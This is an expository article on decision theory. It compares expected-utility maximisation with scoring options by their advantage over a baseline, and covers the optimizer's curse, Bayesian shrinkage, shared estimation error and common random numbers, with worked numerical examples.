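# Choosing with imperfect predictions: advantage over a baseline versus expected utility

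## Expected utility, imperfect predictors and baselines

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its options will bring. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent assigns a number to how good each possible outcome of an option would be, averages those numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities, and takes the option with the highest average. Another approach scores each option by how much better it does than a baseline, usually the current way of acting. A hospital weighing a new treatment protocol, a firm weighing a new stocking rule, or a program that learns by trial and error could use either score, and all of them work from predictions that are partly wrong.

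Expected utility and advantage over a baseline rank the options identically as long as the agent uses one predictor, one set of probabilities and one fixed baseline, as a line of algebra shows. The rankings can differ if any of these conditions fails, and an agent with imperfect predictions has several reasons to drop one.

### Options, states and utilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the vocabulary with a long walk and an umbrella. The *options* are to take the umbrella or to leave it at home. The *states* are the things outside the walker's control that bear on the result, here rain and no rain. An option and a state together fix an outcome, and a *utility* is a number for how good that outcome is. Say that rain has a probability of 0.6, that being dry but encumbered is worth 5 in either state, that getting wet is worth 0,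 and that walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5. Leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the umbrella comes along. In general, for an option *a*,

EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) *U*(*a*, *s*),

where the sum runs over the states *s*, *p*(*s*) is the probability of a state and *U*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of the option in it.

The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. If the three values become 4 for encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for free, their order stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4 for taking it. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every utility, doesn't change which option is best. Subtracting a baseline looks like a change of this second kind, and much of the dispute is about when the two are equivalent.

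### What can be wrong with a prediction

A *predictor* is whatever the agent uses to forecast the outcomes of its options, such as a statistical model, a learned estimator or its own judgement. It is imperfect when the probabilities or utilities used to calculate expected utility are inaccurate, or when the agent doesn't know what they should be. A forecast of a 60 per cent chance of rain is not wrong just because the day turns out dry, and expected utility already accounts for that kind of chance.

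Random error scatters estimates around the truth without favouring either side. In *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons*, Christiano (2013) reports that he tends to get different results when he estimates the same thing several times without remembering his earlier attempts. His separate guesses at two quantities also rarely add up to his guess at their sum. He had seen no research on how general this is. A reader commenting on the essay cites an experiment by Vul and Pashler, who asked people the same trivia question twice, some weeks apart. Averaging one person's two answers gave about a third of the gain in accuracy that comes from asking a second person. So only part of the noise in a person's answers changes between attempts, and the rest persists.

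For an agent with only that one person to ask, the error that remains is systematic. It pushes the estimates the same way every time, so asking again does not remove it. How much harm it does depends on which options it affects. Overrating every option by 4 does not change the ranking, but overrating only the unfamiliar options by 4 may put the wrong one first.

A different problem arises when an agent has several models of the world, each making definite predictions, and cannot tell which is right. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, describes a farmer who must plant corn, plant soy or let a field lie fallow. Either crop costs 1 to grow. The farmer knows that the corn harvest is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 units, and the soy harvest anything from 0.5 to 1, but knows only that corn will sell for between 2 and 4 a unit and soy for between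 2 and 3. Soy never makes a loss, even at its lowest price, so the farmer can rule out leaving the field fallow, which earns nothing. But the expected profit is anywhere from 0 to 1 for corn and from 0.5 to 1.25 for soy, and no amount of knowledge about the harvest would settle which is higher. In Manski's view, the farmer could rationally plant either, and expected utility is an acceptable decision rule with no special status.

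All these kinds of error matter to a chooser only when they lead to a worse choice. Manski's later paper, *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021), considers a clinician who must decide between watching a patient and treating aggressively, where aggressive treatment is better once the probability of illness passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.2, a prediction of 0.9 for a patient whose true probability is 0.6 is far off but still leads to the right treatment. A prediction of 0.21 when the true probability is 0.19 is nearly exact but leads to the wrong treatment, though the loss is small because the two treatments are almost equally good so close to the threshold. With two options, the expected loss is the probability of picking the worse one times the difference in welfare between them. This is one reason to doubt that accuracy on a test sample, which computer scientists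 commonly report, is enough to judge a predictor as a guide to choice. Manski rejects that practice for the further reason that a single test cannot support conclusions beyond itself.

### Baselines and advantage

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a chance of each action, to every situation the agent may meet. The *baseline policy* is the one against which the agent measures alternatives. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) say this is typically the policy currently in use, because a company, hospital or investor often has data generated by its present strategy. When someone uses those data to propose a better strategy, the manager will not usually adopt it untested without some guarantee of how it will perform compared with the old one.

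The baseline is often the only policy the agent has seen in operation, so the predictor may have far more evidence about it than about any other policy. For this reason, the baseline is more than an arbitrary zero point.

An option's *advantage* is its value minus the value of the baseline in the same situation. "Comparative advantage" means the same thing here, and is unrelated to the term in trade theory, which concerns the goods a country can make while giving up the least of other goods. A baseline is also not quite the same as the reference point in prospect theory. A baseline here is part of a rule for choosing, whereas prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's psychological account of how people judge risky outcomes, as gains or losses from something like the status quo.

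Suppose an agent is unsure which of two models of the world is right and gives them equal weight. It has four options, one of which is to continue with the baseline.

| Option | Utility under model 1 | Utility under model 2 | Expected utility | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Small change | 11 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Safe | 5 | 5 | 5 | −1 |
| Bold | 30 | 1 | 15.5 | 9.5 |

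Bold has the highest expected utility, followed by Small change, the baseline and Safe. The last column subtracts the baseline's expected utility of 6 from each option's, which leaves the order unchanged. Subtracting the baseline under each model before averaging also leaves it unchanged. Bold's utility is 20 above the baseline's under model 1 and 1 below it under model 2, and the average of 20 and −1 is again 9.5.

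The equal weights matter. If model 1 has probability *q*, Bold has an expected utility of 1 + 29*q*, Small change has 3 + 8*q*, and Safe has 5 whatever *q* is. Safe ranks first when *q* is below 4/29, or about 0.14, and Bold ranks first above that. Small change beats the baseline under both models, but no weighting of the two models makes it the best choice by expected utility. Recommending it would require a different rule or different numbers. Doubt about the weights can be a reason to use a different rule. In Manski's judgement, averaging over states may appeal to an agent that has a credible basis for its probabilities, but not otherwise.

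### Why subtracting a fixed comparison changes nothing

The agreement between the last two columns of the table is no accident of the numbers. Let *b*(*s*) be the utility of the comparison in state *s*. The expected lead of an option *a* over it is

Σ *p*(*s*) [*U*(*a*, *s*) − *b*(*s*)] = Σ *p*(*s*) *U*(*a*, *s*) − Σ *p*(*s*) *b*(*s*) = EU(*a*) − *B*,

where *B* stands for the last sum. Since *B* does not mention *a*, it is the same number for every option. Take any two options and subtract one lead from the other, and *B* drops out, leaving the difference between their expected utilities. The order survives, and so does the size of every gap.

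The point of comparison can vary between states, as the baseline does in the table, but it must be the same for every option. It can be something other than an option, such as the best utility available in each state. In the table, that utility is 30 under model 1 and 5 under model 2, so using it takes 17.5 off every score. Robert (2025), in *The Principles of Rational Choice*, argues for a rival to expected utility theory but grants that a score built in this way always agrees with it.

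The proof also holds when the predictions are wrong. If the predictor's estimate for Bold is 10 too high, Bold's expected utility and expected advantage are both 10 too high. An error in the baseline estimate shifts every advantage by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. Subtracting the baseline after estimating each option separately therefore doesn't protect an agent from prediction errors. Any benefit of a comparative rule must come from another part of the procedure.

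The argument has a gap because it assumes that *B* and the expected utilities exist. They always do when there are finitely many states and all utilities are finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on rivals to expected utility, describes a case where they do not. In the Pasadena game, a fair coin is flipped until it first lands heads, on flip *n*. The player receives 2ⁿ/*n* dollars if *n* is odd and pays that sum if *n* is even. The probability-weighted payoffs are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Adding them in a different order can give any total, so the game has no expected value. The Altadena game pays exactly one dollar more in every case, so it is plainly better, but it has no expected value either. Colyvan's relative expected utility weights the state-by-state differences between two options by their probabilities,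 and it gives Altadena a lead of one dollar. The two games can therefore be compared even though neither can be evaluated separately, but few practical decisions look like this.

### Where the rankings come apart

In ordinary finite problems, then, a comparative rule can disagree with expected utility only if it changes something the proof relies on, which it can do in four main ways.

An agent can predict the difference between two options directly instead of estimating each one and subtracting. The identity doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only estimates that the agent already has. Christiano proposes making the analysis of one option as similar as possible to the analysis of the other, which is meant to remove the uncertain steps common to both. This relies on *shared error*, meaning prediction error that affects two options alike and so cancels in the subtraction. Petrik and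 colleagues likewise remark that a model's errors often affect the baseline and the improved policy similarly, and so have little effect on the difference between their returns. If the direct estimate of Bold's lead over the baseline differs from 9.5, the ranking may change because the numbers have changed, but the logic of expected utility stays the same.

Another departure is to compute the advantage of one action at a time, assuming the agent returns to the baseline afterwards. This is what "advantage" means in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program improves its policy from rewards. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) write *V*(*s*) for the value of following the current policy from the program's situation *s* (called a "state" in that field), with later rewards counting for less. They write *Q*(*s*,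 *a*) for the value of taking action *a* now and following the current policy from then on. The advantage is *A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*). Within one situation, *V*(*s*) is the same for every action, so *A* and *Q* give the same ranking, as the identity requires. But *Q* measures the value of changing only the current action, so it can miss the benefit of a whole new plan. Suppose a hospital buys a scanner but keeps a protocol under which nobody orders scans. It loses the price of the scanner, so the purchase has a negative advantage, even if buying the scanner and changing the protocol together would be the best thing the hospital could do.

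Some rules use the worst case instead of the average. Petrik and colleagues keep a set of models that their data have not ruled out and look for the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the baseline, meaning its smallest advantage under any of those models. Subtracting the baseline's return does not change how options rank by their average, but it can change how they rank by their worst case, because the model that is worst for an option need not be the one in which it compares worst with the baseline. In the table, Safe has the best worst case, at 5, while Small change has the best worst-case advantage of the four options taken singly. The two rankings agree if the baseline yields the same return under every model, because the subtraction then removes a constant. Petrik and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a baseline whose workings the agent knows exactly.

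Finally, the comparison or the probabilities may vary with the option under evaluation, so that *B* is no longer a single number. In Newcomb's problem, the probabilities vary. A forecaster has placed either $1 million or nothing in a closed box. The chooser may take that box alone or take it together with an open box that holds $1,000. The forecaster put in the million only if she expected the chooser to take the closed box alone, and she is usually right. Suppose the chance of the million is 0.9 for someone who takes one box and 0.1 for someone who takes both, and utility equals dollars. Taking one box then has an expected utility of 900,000, against 101,000 for taking both. But taking both leaves the chooser $1,000 better off whatever the closed box holds, so its expected lead over taking one box is 1,000 under any probabilities. The two measures conflict because *B*, with taking one box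 as the comparison, is 900,000 under the probabilities for taking one box and 100,000 under those for taking both.

Wedgwood (2011), in *Gandalf's solution to the Newcomb problem*, builds a theory that compares options only within each state but weights the results by probabilities that depend on the option. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, a critical discussion, describes the theory as comparing each option's utility with an average of the options' utilities in that state.

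Robert keeps the probabilities fixed and varies the benchmark. In each state, he compares each option with the best of its *alternatives*, so the option that is best in a state has a different benchmark from all the others. With two options, this gives the same ranking as expected utility. In his example, a 1 per cent chance of 1,500 has an expected utility of 15 and a comparative score of 1, while a 2 per cent chance of 700 has an expected utility of 14 and a comparative score of −1. With three or more options, the two rankings can differ. In the four-option table, Safe ties with the baseline on comparative score, although its expected utility is one point lower.

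## Maximising expected utility with corrected predictions

An agent with an unreliable predictor can still maximise expected utility, because expected utility is a rule for acting under uncertainty and the predictor's errors are one more source of uncertainty. The agent treats the number the predictor gives for an option as evidence about the option's value. It corrects each prediction by working out what value to expect given that number and whatever else it knows, and then takes the option with the highest corrected value.

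Let μᵢ be the true value of option *i*, meaning the expected utility the agent would calculate with unlimited time and data, and let *V* be the list of estimates it has in practice. A rule based on *V* selects one option for each possible *V*, and the expected true value of that option is E[μᵢ | *V*]. Choosing the option with the highest E[μᵢ | *V*] does at least as well as any other such rule for every *V*, and therefore on average. "Keep the baseline unless an alternative leads by 2" is one such rule, so it cannot do better. A comparative rule can do better only if it uses evidence missing from *V*, or if the agent gets E[μᵢ | *V*] wrong. The argument also assumes that the agent wants the highest average true value, which coherence arguments for expected utility are meant to justify.

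### The optimizer's curse

Many agents skip the correction and take the option with the highest raw estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that these agents should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. A high estimate comes partly from a high value and partly from a positive error, so the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than estimated.

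The proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) takes one line. Let *w* be the option with the highest estimate and *b* the option that is truly best. Then

*V_w* − μ_*w* ≥ *V_w* − μ_*b* ≥ *V_b* − μ_*b*.

The left inequality holds because no option is worth more than *b*, and the right one holds because no estimate is higher than *V_w*. The last term is zero on average because the estimate of *b* is unbiased, so the average overestimate of *w* is zero or more, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

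Smith and Winkler's simplest case gives a sense of the size. All *n* options have exactly the same value, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The winner's error is then the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. If Φ(*v*) is the chance that one draw falls below *v*, the chance that all of them do is Φ(*v*)ⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the largest draw, *n*Φ(*v*)ⁿ⁻¹φ(*v*), where φ is the normal density. Its mean is

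∫ *v* *n* Φ(*v*)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(*v*) d*v* = *n*(*n* − 1) ∫ Φ(*v*)ⁿ⁻² φ(*v*)² d*v*,

where the second form comes from integration by parts. For two options this is 1/√π, or 0.56, and for three it is 3/(2√π), or 0.85. Larger numbers of options need a computer, which gives 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. An agent choosing among ten equally good investments, with a standard error of $1 million in each valuation, will overvalue its choice by $1.54 million on average.

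The curse is weaker when the options differ in value, because the best one is then more likely to have the highest prediction. Smith and Winkler considered three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, and originally reported an average overestimate of 0.22 for Δ = 1. They corrected this to 0.54 in 2007. Even at Δ = 2, where the agent picks the best option 92 per cent of the time, the average overestimate is still 0.21.

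Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment*, looked for the effect in 5,610 decisions on transport infrastructure projects, each with 1 to 33 alternatives. Costs exceeded the estimates by $2.77 billion in total. They attribute only about 24 per cent of the overrun to the usual explanation, biased estimates from promoters who are too optimistic or deliberately bid low, and the rest to selection. The split depends on their statistical model, since nobody observes what the rejected alternatives would have cost. If the split is roughly right, training estimators to be less optimistic would remove only a small part of the disappointment.

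An inflated forecast need not lead to a bad decision, as the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). If the options are equally good, the agent loses nothing by picking the one it overestimates most. The overestimate still matters if the agent uses the forecast to set a budget or to decide whether to act at all.

Subtracting a baseline from the raw estimates does not remove the curse. If the baseline's estimate is unbiased, the winner's apparent lead over the baseline is too large by the same average amount as the winner's estimate. If three proposals are exactly as good as current practice, the best-looking one will appear better by 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error, on average.

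Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found a large effect of this kind in a simulation of refugee resettlement. The task was to assign refugees to cities with limited places so that as many as possible would find work. The simulation was built so that no assignment could beat random assignment. They then applied a published method that fits a model to past data, chooses the assignment the model favours, and uses model predictions to estimate the gain. The method's estimated gain was around 60 per cent over random assignment. Published estimates for real refugees range from 22 to 75 per cent. The simulation shows that a large estimated advantage over a baseline is weak evidence when it comes from the kind of model that chose the policy, though it doesn't prove that the published gains are false. Bastani and colleagues say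 that one of the teams behind those estimates has since obtained promising preliminary results with a method that does not rely on predicted outcomes. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from a policy based on data, 53 had evaluated the policy with the kind of model that chose it.

### Shrinkage

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, the agent's probability distribution for the option's value before it sees the estimate. Suppose the prior is normal with mean *m* and standard deviation τ, and the estimate *V* equals the true value plus a normal error with standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a true value μ, given the estimate, is proportional to

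exp[−(μ − *m*)²/2τ² − (*V* − μ)²/2σ²].

This is another normal distribution, so its mean is at its peak, where (μ − *m*)/τ² = (*V* − μ)/σ². Solving for μ gives the corrected estimate:

E[μ | *V*] = *m* + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] (*V* − *m*).

The fraction in square brackets is the weight on the estimate. If the error is small compared with the spread of the prior, the weight is close to 1 and the correction hardly changes the estimate. If the error is large, the weight is close to 0 and the corrected estimate is close to the prior mean.

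The correction can change which option comes first. Take a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for both of these options:

| Option | Raw estimate | Error standard deviation | Weight on estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested | 3 | 2 | 1/5 | 0.6 |
| Well measured | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4/5 | 1.2 |

The untested option has twice the raw estimate of the well-measured option but half the corrected estimate. If the errors are independent, it still has about a 27 per cent chance of being better. Its raw estimate would have to exceed 6 for it to have the higher expected value.

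When all the options have the same prior and equally large errors, shrinkage moves every estimate the same fraction of the way to the same point. This corrects the forecast but doesn't change the order of the options.

Choosing the option with the highest corrected estimate does not bring the optimizer's curse back if the prior and the error sizes are right. A reader commenting on Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a popular account of Smith and Winkler's paper, objected that it should, because the correction only produces a new batch of estimates. Raw estimates are unbiased for a given true value, but the agent does not know the true value when it chooses. It knows *V*, and the corrected estimates are right on average for any given *V*. Since *V* also determines which option wins, knowing that an option won adds no information.

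For the same reason, as Senn (2008) points out, the amount of shrinkage doesn't depend on how many options the agent examined, even though the curse gets worse with more options. Suppose the prior and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, so that the correction halves every estimate. The highest of three raw estimates averages 1.20 and the highest of ten averages 2.18. The true values of those winners average 0.60 and 1.09, so halving is right in both cases.

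### What the correction does for a baseline

If the well-measured option in the table is the current policy and the untested one is a new proposal, the agent keeps the current policy even though the proposal has the higher raw estimate. It does this without needing an extra rule that favours the status quo.

The protection disappears when the current policy is known to be poor. Suppose its estimate is −1 with an error of 0.5, and a new proposal has an estimate of −2 with an error of 2. These estimates shrink to −0.8 and −0.4, so the agent should switch to the proposal even though its raw estimate is worse. The current policy is almost certainly below average, whereas the evidence against the proposal is weak. A rule that stays with the baseline until improvement is assured would reject the proposal. Keeping the current policy in this case requires a reason other than noise in the estimates,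 such as the cost of changing or a special aversion to making things worse.

### A wrong prior or a wrong error size

The correction is only as good as the numbers that go into it. Changing one assumption at a time in the example above is enough to restore the original order:

| Assumption | Untested, corrected | Well measured, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Prior standard deviation 3 | 2.08 | 1.46 |
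| Prior mean 2 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Error of untested option 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The untested option ranks first if the prior standard deviation exceeds about 1.87, the prior mean exceeds 1, or the option's own error falls below about 1.22. An agent could easily be that uncertain about its prior or its errors.

A prior that is too wide only partly corrects the curse. Suppose three options are equally good and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, but the agent assumes that the options' true values also have a standard deviation of 1. It halves the estimates when it should ignore them, and still overestimates the winner by 0.42 on average. A prior that is too narrow makes the agent dismiss good evidence for unusually good options.

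Modern prediction methods often include shrinkage, but this may not help with choosing between options. Bastani and colleagues give an example that uses ridge regression, which pulls a model's coefficients towards zero to stop the model from fitting noise, and is equivalent to putting a normal prior on the coefficients. They show that the resulting bias can be small on past data and still produce arbitrarily large false gains once a new policy changes which cases matter. Using separate halves of the data to choose the policy and to evaluate it does not prevent this. A prior that works well for prediction can therefore be wrong for judging options.

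Misjudging the error is just as serious. When a forecast looks too good, people often multiply it by a cautious figure such as 10 per cent. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objects to this in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). The right discount depends on how noisy the estimate is, how strong the prior is and how far the estimate is from the prior, and a round figure reflects none of these.

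He illustrates the point with Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens immense harm if refused. Suppose past experience gives the value of one's actions a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that complying is worth *X*, but the error in the claim also has a standard deviation of *X*. A donor who sees a 99.99 per cent chance that the claim is worthless still values compliance at 0.0001*X*, which grows without limit as the claim gets larger. The shrinkage formula instead gives *X*/(*X*² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1 and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000, so beyond a certain point larger claims count for less. This result depends on the normal distributions, and heavy-tailed ones, which make extreme values more likely, can reverse it. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the essay, accepted shrinkage but denied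 that a normal or log-normal prior suits such cases.

### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Karnofsky mainly criticised estimating a charity's impact from a formula with many guessed inputs and then giving to whichever charity scores highest. Someone who does this has no reason to prefer a solid estimate to a shaky one. Someone who chose restaurants the same way would pick one with three reviews averaging 5 stars over one with 200 averaging 4.75.

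A beer-rating site that Karnofsky cites avoids this by adding 10 imaginary reviews to each beer at the site-wide average of 3.66. Its formula gives the two restaurants 3.97 and 4.70. This is another form of shrinkage, in which the average of a beer with *v* reviews gets a weight of *v*/(*v* + 10). That weight is correct if the variance among individual reviews of a beer is ten times the variance in true quality across beers. Karnofsky notes that the site doesn't formally justify the number 10. In principle, it could do so by measuring those two variances in its own ratings.

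No such data exist for charities. A donor assessing a deworming charity could base the prior on other deworming charities, on health charities or on charities in general, and doesn't know the true average for any of them. Karnofsky thinks a prior limited to what the donor can name and justify may be less accurate than intuition, which draws on far more experience. He admits that people can also use intuition as an excuse to believe what they want. He concludes that donors should make these adjustments but can rarely make them well with an explicit formula.

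Ord replied that the essay treated two questions as one: whether to choose the option with the highest expected value, and how to calculate that value. Karnofsky's examples count against raw estimates, as Ord agreed, but not against maximising. This seems right, because the essay's formal argument is itself a calculation of expected value. Karnofsky also wrote in the discussion that he found the language of expected value acceptable in concept but troublesome in practice.

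Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for the essay, thought that Ord's distinction understated the practical objection. He compared explicit expected-value calculations to explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth, which is valid in principle but useless in practice. Concepts such as good incentives or social stability may lead to better choices than a formula full of guesses. Another commenter, Jonah S., replied that charities may differ in effectiveness by many orders of magnitude, and that intuition often misses differences that large. Each point seems sound for some decisions. A donor choosing between similar charities may lose little by relying on judgement, while one comparing very different causes could overlook a thousandfold difference.

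A calculation by David Barry, also in the comments, shows how much the prior can matter. He took a published estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, saves a life for about $100, and assumed that this was among the best 5 per cent of results for charities of that kind. If the middle 95 per cent of those charities span a factor of ten in cost-effectiveness, the typical one saves a life for $260. If they span a factor of 10,000, it saves a life for $4,500. Barry later noted that he should also have shrunk the $100 estimate itself.

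GiveWell still prefers partial corrections. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, it responds to critics who wanted it to model uncertainty explicitly. It says that sceptical adjustments to key inputs already deal with most of the optimizer's curse, but admits that it has not made them consistently. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* argues for giving every input a distribution and shrinking the final result. The two approaches can agree, because if a model multiplies independent quantities, replacing each with its correct expected value gives the correct expected product. They will differ when inputs are correlated or when analysts adjust some inputs and forget others.

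### Getting by without an agreed prior

Ben-Haim also asks where the probability distributions in the Bayesian remedy are supposed to come from. Manski shares this doubt and prefers to judge a procedure by its maximum regret, the furthest it can fall short of the best choice in any state considered possible. Others try to learn the prior from data.

Sometimes the agent can estimate the correction from the options themselves. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. The first label reads 50 and is exact. The other nine read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, but each of these numbers includes the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The rolls alone would produce a variance of 66.5, and the nine numbers have a variance of 71.5, which leaves only about 5 for real differences between the boxes. Shrinking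 60 towards the average of 48.6 accordingly gives about 49.4, so the agent should take the exact 50. The commenter then reveals that each of the nine boxes held 45 coins, so the correction prevented a mistake, although nine numbers are too few to estimate the variance reliably.

An agent can also build a prior from the results of earlier studies. *Default informative priors for effect sizes* (2021) starts with the ratio of each study's estimate to its standard error. It removes the known noise from the distribution of these ratios to get the distribution of true effects relative to the standard error, then multiplies by a new study's standard error to get a prior for that study. The prior's width is therefore proportional to the new study's standard error. If the ratios are normally distributed around zero, every estimate shrinks by the same fraction, and the reversal in the table above disappears.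 Scaling the prior this way may be reasonable where researchers run larger studies to look for smaller effects, but it makes less sense for a proposal whose estimate is noisy only because nobody has tried it.

A 1955 result by Charles Stein seems to avoid the problem of priors in estimation, but it doesn't always change which option an agent chooses. As Morris and Lysy (2012) explain in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, an agent estimating three or more normal means can shrink the separate sample averages towards any fixed point and reduce the expected total squared error, whatever the true means are. If the errors are equally large and the estimates shrink towards a common point, the order of the options stays the same, so the agent makes the same choice as before.

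Much of the recent work on selected winners also aims to describe the winner accurately after the choice. In 2007, Gelman and two co-authors proposed a parametric bootstrap, in which the analyst simulates new data from a fitted model, repeats the selection, and measures how far the simulated winners' estimates exceed their known values. Bastani and colleagues survey newer methods, including confidence intervals that account for an option having won. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports less bias than existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, and intervals that contain the true value more reliably, even when the modelling assumptions are substantially wrong. This is encouraging for agents that distrust their priors, but both measures assess the estimate of the winner, not whether a different option should have won.

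Some other methods that Bastani and colleagues cite change which policy the agent chooses. In 2025, two groups proposed selecting policies partly for how likely they are to show a statistically significant gain on held-out data. This gives up some expected performance in return for a gain the agent can verify.

### Errors that options share

Correcting each estimate separately is right only if the errors are independent. Smith and Winkler note that they often are not. For example, rival plans for developing an oil field may all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there. In their illustration, two equally good options each have an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the chosen option is overestimated by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors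 are identical, the average overestimate is zero.

An agent that ignores shared error can choose wrongly. Suppose options A and B have independent priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their estimates are 3 and 1, and both contain the same error, which has a standard deviation of 2. Option C is worth exactly 1. Shrinking each estimate separately gives 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, so C looks best. But the shared error cancels when the estimates are subtracted, so A is worth exactly 2 more than B. The error is also probably positive, because the estimates have a high average. Applying Bayes' rule to both estimates together gives (5 × 3 − 4 × 1)/9 = 1.22 for A and (5 × 1 − 4 × 3)/9 = −0.78 for B, so A is the best choice. An agent can therefore benefit from shared error while still maximising expected utility, provided it knows which errors its options share and roughly how large they are.

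## Predicting differences instead of separate values

An agent often doesn't know which errors its estimates share, but it may still be able to predict the difference between the options directly, leaving out whatever affects both equally. Christiano argues for this in *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons*, starting with two people who are unbiased but still choose badly.

### Alice and Bob

Alice and Bob have a year to choose between two interventions, X and Y, which both do good by reducing carbon emissions. To save time, Alice estimates the value of X and Bob estimates the value of Y. Alice estimates how many units of emissions X prevents and how much each unit matters for people's lives, then multiplies the two numbers. Bob does the same for Y. They trust each other completely and choose whichever intervention has the higher product.

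X is better than Y exactly when it prevents more emissions, so their choice doesn't depend on how much a unit of emissions matters. But Alice and Bob have each guessed how much it matters separately, and the difference between their guesses can outweigh the difference between the interventions.

Suppose X prevents 110 units and Y prevents 100, and Alice and Bob know both figures exactly. Each unit is worth 1, but they have to guess this, and their guesses have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. Alice multiplies X's 110 units by her guess, and Bob multiplies Y's 100 units by his. Alice's product averages 110 with a standard deviation of 22, and Bob's averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20. The difference averages 10 with a standard deviation of √(22² + 20²) = 29.7, so X comes out ahead only about 63 per cent of the time. Comparing 110 units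 with 100 gives the right answer every time. Shrinking each product separately towards a common prior mean would hardly help, because the two errors are almost the same size, so the order would rarely change.

### When subtraction reduces the error

For any two estimates *X̂* and *Ŷ*,

Var(*X̂* − *Ŷ*) = Var(*X̂*) + Var(*Ŷ*) − 2 Cov(*X̂*, *Ŷ*).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the two errors tend to go in the same direction. Alice and Bob worked independently, so theirs was zero. Their chance of choosing correctly would have changed as follows if their guesses at the worth of a unit had been correlated:

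| Correlation between the guesses | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 36.4 | 61% |
| 0 | 29.7 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 21.1 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 9.6 | 85% |
| 1 | 2.0 | practically 100% |

Most of the gain comes when the correlation is close to perfect. In the last row, Alice and Bob use the same guess, and a 20 per cent error in that guess changes only the size of X's 10-unit lead.

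Having one person make both estimates therefore helps less than it might seem. A commenter on Christiano's essay infers from Vul and Pashler's trivia experiment that about two-thirds of the variance in a person's individual error is stable and a third changes between attempts. If that held for guesses about emissions, Alice would choose correctly only 72 per cent of the time if she made both estimates herself some weeks apart.

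When two estimates each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). This is smaller than σ² only if ρ is above ½, so an agent can know the difference between two options better than it knows either value only when the options share most of their error. If the errors are independent, subtraction doubles the variance. Someone who wants to know how good one treatment is, perhaps to decide whether it justifies its price, would therefore only add noise by subtracting an imprecise estimate for an unrelated treatment. But someone choosing between two treatments needs the difference anyway, and can only try to increase the covariance.

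Paired statistical tests estimate differences by measuring two treatments on the same subjects. When an agent compares every option with a single baseline estimate, the error in that estimate shifts all the comparisons equally and does not affect the ranking. If the agent makes a new baseline estimate for each option, the errors differ and make the ranking noisier.

### Common random numbers

An agent that simulates its options can create shared error on purpose. Suppose a backgammon program judges each legal move by *rollout*, which means playing many simulated games from the resulting position and averaging the scores. With fresh dice for every game, a move may look better just because its games had luckier rolls. If the program uses the same sequences of rolls for every move, a lucky sequence tends to raise all the scores, and much of the luck cancels in the differences between them. This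 technique is called *common random numbers*. The number of games needed to estimate the difference between two moves to a given accuracy is proportional to the variance of that difference, so a correlation of 0.9 between equally noisy scores cuts the number of games by a factor of ten.

Suppose two options are simulated under the same random events. Let *D* be the first option's error in one run, meaning the result minus that option's true average, and let *D*′ be the second option's error under the same events. Sharing the events makes the estimated difference between the options more accurate than using independent events if and only if the average of *DD*′ is positive (Bertsekas, 2019, *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*).

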